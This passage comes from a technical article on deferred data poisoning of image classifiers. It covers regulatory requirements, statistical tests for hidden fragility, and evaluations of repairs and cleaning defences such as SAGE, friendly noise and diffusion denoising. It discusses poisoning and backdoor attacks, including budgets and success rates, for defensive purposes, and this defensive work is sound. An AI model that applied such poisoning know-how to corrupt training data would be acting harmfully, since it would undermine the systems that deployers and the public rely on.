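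Dahme's exact figures should be treated with some caution. If the clean network had recognised most trucks, the attack should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy didn't change. Either the clean network already confused many trucks with vehicles other than cars, or accuracy on other classes rose after the attack. Dahme doesn't report the clean network's accuracy on trucks, so we can't tell which. It is also surprising that the network classified nearly all trucks as cars when about three quarters of the truck recordings still had the right label.

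The sample is also small. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 39 trucks, and the results come from one compact network and three training seeds. Another experiment reportedly changed 192 truck labels, although the training data contained only about 182 trucks. These problems don't affect the formula, which is simple arithmetic, but the 95.7% figure needs independent confirmation.

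### What laws and guidelines require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses both the cause and the effects of hidden fragility in high-risk AI systems. Paragraph 5 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its environment, which would plausibly cover sensor noise and fog. A provider that treated the two paragraphs as unrelated tasks could easily overlook poisoning that shows up only in bad weather.

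Paragraph 4 also suggests backup systems for robustness. Two models trained on the same poisoned data would be poor backups for each other, for the reasons given above.

Article 15 requires providers to state accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy. It also requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and names adversarial examples as a threat, so high clean accuracy isn't enough to satisfy the article. It doesn't specify which corruptions, attack methods or perturbation budgets a provider has to test, though it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

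These obligations don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it is 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

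Technical standards could supply the missing detail. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) reports that the EU had so far adopted only one international standard on robustness, a general overview of ways to assess neural networks. The paper proposes that assessments state both the performance that has to hold up ("robustness of what") and the disturbances it has to withstand ("robustness to what"). For hidden fragility, the first might be accuracy on each class, and the second might be stated levels of noise, compression and mild attack. The paper also recommends combining general standards with rules for particular fields, which makes sense because a road camera and a medical scanner face different disturbances.

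In the United States, NIST describes its guidelines on attacks against AI as voluntary. The guidelines classify attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and describe possible countermeasures. In their terms, deferred poisoning requires "training data control" but no control over the labels. An attacker who relies on natural noise also doesn't need "testing data control".

The guidelines don't cover flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use, such as ordinary inaccuracy. That limit is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but it could hinder the investigation of a real failure. If a poisoned classifier misread signs in heavy rain, the operator would probably treat the errors as a quality problem and might never consult guidance on poisoning.

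## Testing for hidden fragility and repairing it

A deployer can test a classifier for hidden fragility without knowing whether anyone tampered with its training data. To do so, the deployer measures how much accuracy the classifier loses under realistic disturbances and small attacks, then compares that loss with the loss of reference models. Published experiments have used every part of this test, but none of the poisoning studies combined them.

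### Designing the test

The tester should use disturbances that the equipment supplying the pictures is likely to face. For a road camera, they might be sensor noise at dusk, motion blur, rain on the lens and the compression that the data link requires. To reproduce sensor noise, the tester can photograph a still scene many times, record how much the pixels vary at each brightness, and add the same variation to clear test pictures. For compression, the tester can just run those pictures through the camera's own encoder. Fog is harder to imitate, so the tester should collect and label some real foggy pictures. All test pictures have to come from a source that the data supplier couldn't alter, because tampered test pictures can make a fragile model look robust.

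Testers need to apply each disturbance at four or five strengths, from barely visible to worse than anything they expect in use. Suppose the reference models lose 1, 2, 4 and 9 points of accuracy as JPEG quality falls through four settings, and the suspect model loses 1, 5, 12 and 20. The excess loss is 0, 3, 8 and 11 points, so a test at only the mildest setting would not reveal the fragility.

The reference models should have the same design, training settings and number of training pictures as the suspect model, and run on the same software. Their data should show similar scenes but come from a trusted source.

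Evasion attacks test for fragility to chosen perturbations, which a noise test can miss. Budgets should rise from 1/255 through 2/255 and 4/255 to 8/255, because an ordinary network may have no accuracy left to lose at the larger budgets. The type of attack matters too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 4/255, before and after fine-tuning it on attacked pictures. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 38% to 61% under single-step FGSM and from 0.2% to 57% under 20-step PGD, so a test with FGSM alone would have missed more than half of the improvement.

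The researchers attribute the narrower gap between FGSM and PGD after fine-tuning to lower curvature. A tester can therefore compare the two attacks as a quick check for high curvature. Ordinary clean networks also show a wide gap, so the gap is suspicious only if it is much wider in the suspect model than in the reference models.

The tester should also list the results by class, since an average can hide one class that has become fragile.

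### How many pictures the test needs

To compare two accuracies p₁ and p₂ on independent sets of pictures, the tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

pictures for each model. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally accurate, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

Telling an accuracy of 80% from one of 78% takes about 6,500 pictures per model, but about 27 are enough to tell 80% from 45%, the accuracies of the reference and poisoned VGG16 under Gaussian noise. Running both models on the same pictures usually reduces the number needed. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the pictures, about 2,000 are enough to detect the 2-point difference. Measuring an excess loss takes more pictures because it combines four accuracies. With independent sets of pictures and a clean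 accuracy of 90% for both models, detecting an excess loss of 2 points takes about 10,000 pictures per accuracy.

Results for single classes need large samples as well. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in one class takes about 290 pictures of that class per model. With only 39, the test would reliably detect a fall from 80% only if it were about 29 points or more. Testing ten classes under five disturbances at five strengths makes 250 comparisons, of which 12 or 13 would look significant by chance at a 5% threshold. Dividing that threshold by 250 prevents most of these false alarms but raises the requirement from 290 pictures to about 770.

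Clean models also differ from one another, and testing on more pictures doesn't solve this harder problem. If accuracy in noise has a standard deviation s of 1 point between training seeds, about one pair of clean models in six will differ by 2 points or more. With 6,500 pictures, a tester could show that such a difference is real, but the difference would not be evidence of tampering.

The tester has to estimate s from the reference models, and the estimate is poor when there are only a few of them. Student's t distribution allows for this. The table shows the threshold for flagging an excess loss, as a multiple of the estimated s, that keeps the chance of a false alarm near 0.1%.

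| Number of reference models | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious excess loss, as a multiple of s | 22 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

Three reference models are nearly useless, and ten seem a sensible minimum. For the ResNet-50 networks under pixelation, where s was 2.4 points, ten models give a threshold of 10.3 points, compared with 7.5 if the tester knew s exactly. The VGG16's excess loss of 21 points under Gaussian noise would be suspicious even with five reference models and the same s. A developer who can't do ten full training runs could fine-tune one pretrained network with ten seeds, but this leaves out variation from pretraining.

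### Testing without trusted training data

A deployer without trusted training data can't train proper reference models, but needs only a trusted test set to check whether the suspect model is good enough for its job. For example, a road-sign reader that is 45% accurate under ordinary evening image noise is unacceptable, whether or not poisoning is the cause.

Finding out whether someone tampered with the data is harder. The deployer can buy data from a second supplier and train the same design on each dataset separately. If one model is much more fragile, its data are worth inspecting, though poor picture quality could also be the cause. If the original data came from several sources, the deployer can leave out one source at a time and see whether robustness recovers. Each run should leave out the same number of pictures, because the size of the training set can also affect robustness. Splitting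 one supplier's data at random doesn't help, since both halves would contain the same poison.

Inspecting the training pictures by eye is unlikely to reveal the tampering. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected the results of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned pictures that had altered content but correct labels. The same study examined five defences that rely on a sample of supposedly clean pictures. These failed when less than 1% of the sample was poisoned, and one failed with a single poisoned picture among 100. Photographing and labelling new test pictures is therefore safer than picking normal-looking ones from the supplier's dataset.

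### Repairs tried on deferred poisoning

If the test reveals hidden fragility, the safest repair is to retrain on data from another source. Where that isn't possible, the developer can change the training method. Early stopping limits the harm from memorised wrong labels, and a larger defence budget repaired most of the damage from the stability attack. However, He and colleagues don't report testing either method against deferred poisoning.

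They tried other repairs on a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures. Cutout hides a random square of each training picture. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for parameters that keep the loss low even when they change slightly. TRADES trains the network to be accurate on clean pictures and to give similar outputs when an attack perturbs them. In the table, a larger ρ̂ means a more robust network.

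| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | ρ̂ with FGSM (%) | ρ̂ with PGD (%) | ρ̂ with DeepFool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 81 | 1.62 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Poisoned, no repair | 76 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Cutout | 77 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| "Gaussian" augmentation | 78 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Greyscale | 73 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| JPEG compression | 79 | 1.16 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 79 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
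| Adversarial training | 79 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Randomized smoothing | 75 | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| TRADES | 78 | 1.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Curvature penalty | 71 | 1.93 | 1.31 | 1.54 |

All three robustness measures concern deliberately chosen perturbations. He and colleagues didn't test the repaired networks on images with random noise, which is a serious omission because sensitivity to natural noise is one of the main dangers they attribute to the attack. Gaussian augmentation, for example, barely changed ρ̂, but it could still have helped the network classify noisy pictures if it consisted of adding noise. They don't say whether "Gaussian" means noise or blur.

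JPEG compression of the training pictures was the best of the simple alterations, but by DeepFool's measure it recovered only a quarter of the lost robustness. With ResNet-50, it may have made the fragility worse. In the 2024 preprint, He and colleagues report that compression restored that network's clean accuracy to 78%, the same as the reference, but its DeepFool-based ρ̂ was 0.49%, compared with 1.21% for the reference. Sharpness-aware minimization also restored clean accuracy to 78% and left ρ̂ even lower, at 0.39%. Both treatments reversed the drop in clean accuracy, which a developer would notice, but left the network fragile. A developer therefore has to repeat the robustness test after any repair rather than rely on a recovery in clean accuracy.

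As measured by DeepFool, adversarial training, randomized smoothing and TRADES recovered 47% to 62% of the robustness that ResNet-18 had lost. It is hard to judge how much the poison weakened these defences, because He and colleagues didn't apply them to networks trained on clean data. They also don't state the budget used in adversarial training. On clean data, adversarial training normally makes a network far more robust than ordinary training does, yet here it left the network less robust than one trained ordinarily on clean data. Either much of the poison's effect survived adversarial training, or the attack used in training was weak.

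### Why flat over the weights doesn't mean flat over the inputs

Sharpness-aware minimization had almost no effect on the DeepFool measure. He et al. suggest that this is because it flattens the loss with respect to the model's weights, while deferred poisoning steepens the loss with respect to the input.

A tiny network shows that these are different properties. Let its score be a · b · x, where a and b are weights and x is the input, and let L″ be the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score. The loss then has these curvatures:

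- with respect to the input x: (ab)² L″;
- with respect to the weight b: (ax)² L″.

If x = 1, a = 10 and b = 1, both curvatures are 100 L″. Changing both weights to √10, or about 3.16, keeps their product at 10, so the network gives the same output for every input, with the same margin and input curvature. But the curvature with respect to b falls to 10 L″, and the largest curvature over both weights together also falls. Training for flatness in the weights could therefore make this change and leave the network just as fragile. The same rescaling between layers is possible in ReLU networks, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

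The two kinds of flatness are somewhat related. The first layer multiplies the picture by a matrix of weights W, so a small change to the picture has the same effect as some small change to W. A network that tolerated every small change to W would therefore also tolerate small changes to the picture. However, sharpness-aware minimization usually tests one weight change for a whole batch of pictures, instead of the worst change for each picture, so it gives only weak protection against changes to the picture.

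### Penalising input curvature

The last repair in the table adds a penalty on input curvature to the training loss. It was the only repair that raised all three robustness measures above the reference model's. But it cut clean accuracy to 71%, 5 points below the unrepaired network and 10 below the reference. In the preprint's results for VGG16 and ResNet-50, the penalty raised the PGD and DeepFool measures above the reference but left the FGSM measure slightly below it, and clean accuracy ended 9 and 10 points below the reference, respectively.

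He and colleagues present this as a new way of training, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had proposed such a penalty in 2018. Their method, CURE, penalises the average of

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖² / h²,

where z is a direction and h is a small step. This is large when the gradient changes quickly near the picture. If z is random with independent standard normal entries and h is very small, the average equals tr(HᵀH), the same quantity that the deferred poisoner tries to raise.

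The lost accuracy seems to be a normal effect of the penalty rather than an after-effect of the poison. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE to a wide ResNet trained on clean data, clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 83.1%, while accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 0% to 41.4%. Because the penalty also makes clean-trained networks more robust, the ordinary reference model is too low a standard for the repair. A network trained on clean data with the same penalty might be more robust than the repaired one, so the poison could still be doing some harm.

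There is some theoretical reason to hope the penalty also helps with random noise. In a ReLU network with ten classes, at most nine of the curvatures at a picture are nonzero, so tr(H) is at most 3√tr(HᵀH). Because tr(H) determines the average rise in loss under very weak noise, lowering the penalised quantity lowers the upper limit on that rise. This argument holds only while the noise stays within one linear region of the network, which stronger noise may leave.

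Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also warn that a network with small gradients can be hard to attack with gradient-based methods and still be vulnerable. Before relying on a network repaired in this way, a developer should also test it with random noise and with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

### Cleaning the training data

Another approach is to remove or disrupt the poison before the network learns from it. Detectors that recognise a trigger by its uneven response to corruption don't help, because deferred poisoning has no trigger. Three other cleaning methods might help, but their developers tested them only against targeted and backdoor attacks, not against poisoning meant to reduce robustness.

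All three were tested against gradient matching, a targeted attack that makes a network misclassify one chosen image. In the experiments below, the attacker altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255, and the victim trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. The training schedules differed, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Cleaning method | Attack success before / after (%) | Clean accuracy before / after (%) |
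|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 95 / 5 | 94.9 / 89.9 |
| Friendly noise plus random noise | 75 / 0 | 93.5 / 91.5 |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.1 | 65 / 9 | 92.3 / 86.5 |

SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, looks for pictures that resemble known poisons. It starts with 22 training pictures that an expert has examined: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a different dataset converts every picture into 256 numbers, and the method measures the similarity cᵢⱼ between pictures i and j by the angle between their lists of numbers. The poison score of picture i is

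gᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τcᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τcᵢⱼ),

where j runs over the 22 examined pictures, gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean picture, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes pictures that score 0.5 or more. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons, 0.7 to the two clean pictures of its class and 0.2 to the other 18. With τ = 13, its score is 0.93 and SAGE removes it. With τ = 3.5, its score is 0.44 and it stays. Han and colleagues report both values of τ for what appear to be the same settings, so it isn't clear which one they used.

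Against three targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and removed no more than 2% of the training set, although 35% to 51% of the removed pictures were clean. It was less effective against four backdoor attacks, whose triggers still worked on 13% to 46% of pictures, down from about 90%. Removing pictures probably caused little of the 5-point loss of clean accuracy in the table, since a competing method that removed only about 225, under 0.5% of the dataset, ended with nearly the same accuracy.

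Finding the two confirmed poisons could be the hardest part. If 1% of the pictures are poisoned, an expert who inspects them at random has to examine about 200 to come across two, and might not recognise them.

SAGE is also poorly suited to deferred poisoning. If the attacker altered every picture, SAGE would have no clean ones to keep. If the attacker altered 40%, SAGE would have to discard 20,000 pictures and detect changes of 3/255, whereas the faintest poison in its targeted tests had a budget of 8/255.

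Friendly noise keeps every picture but covers the poison with other changes. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, first train the network for five passes through the data. They then find the largest change to each picture, up to 16/255, that hardly affects the network's output. For the rest of training, they add this fixed change and fresh random noise to the picture on every pass.

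They argue that effective poisons create small regions around the training pictures where the loss rises sharply, and that the added noise smooths these regions out. Deferred poisoning deliberately makes the loss curve sharply around the pictures, so friendly noise looks more promising against it than SAGE does. But the friendly change avoids the directions to which the network is most sensitive, which are the ones a repair would have to flatten. The random noise covers them only weakly, because it moves a picture very little in any one direction.

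The friendly noise may not be necessary. When Liu and colleagues used only random noise, drawn evenly from a range twice as wide, the attack also failed every time and clean accuracy was 91.6%. The full method also reduced the success rate of Sleeper Agent, the only backdoor attack in the study, from 83% to 22%. When the victim retrained only the network's last layer, however, a targeted attack still succeeded 35% of the time, and the method reduced clean accuracy from 92% to 79%.

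Diffusion denoising tries to remove the poison from training pictures. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures step by step. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, add Gaussian noise to every training picture, remove it with a diffusion model, and train the classifier on the results. The noise masks the faint poison, and the diffusion model reconstructs a plausible picture without it.

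The tests covered four targeted and three backdoor attacks. When the victim fine-tuned an existing network, noise with σ = 0.1 cut the success rate of the targeted attacks to 4% or less and lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 point. The noise lowered clean accuracy more when the victim trained from scratch. In that setting, raising σ to 0.25 reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 9% to 3%, but clean accuracy fell to 72%. Starting from a network pretrained on a large version of ImageNet raised that accuracy to 79%.

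The method can also give a guarantee, which works like randomized smoothing applied to the training set. The developer makes many noisy copies of the dataset, denoises each, trains a classifier on each and has the classifiers vote on the label of each test picture. If a share p of the classifiers chooses the winning label, no poison with a total size below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the result. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks for this, which took 1.7 days on one graphics card.

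That guarantee is far too small for deferred poisoning. Even with σ = 1 and 99.9% agreement, it covers changes with a combined length of only about 3.1. Changing every value of one CIFAR-10 picture by 3/255 gives a length of 0.65, and doing this to all 50,000 pictures gives a combined length of about 146. The guarantee also covers only the answers to test pictures fixed in advance, so a tester could apply it to a set of noisy pictures but not to perturbations that an attacker chooses after seeing the finished model.

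Denoising without the guarantee might still work, because noise with σ = 0.1 is at least four times as large as a 3/255 alteration. But JPEG compression also disturbs faint alterations, and it restored clean accuracy much better than robustness, so denoising may do the same. Denoising also removes some natural grain from the training pictures, which could make a network trained on them more sensitive to camera noise. Hong and colleagues measured clean accuracy and attack success, but not accuracy under noise.
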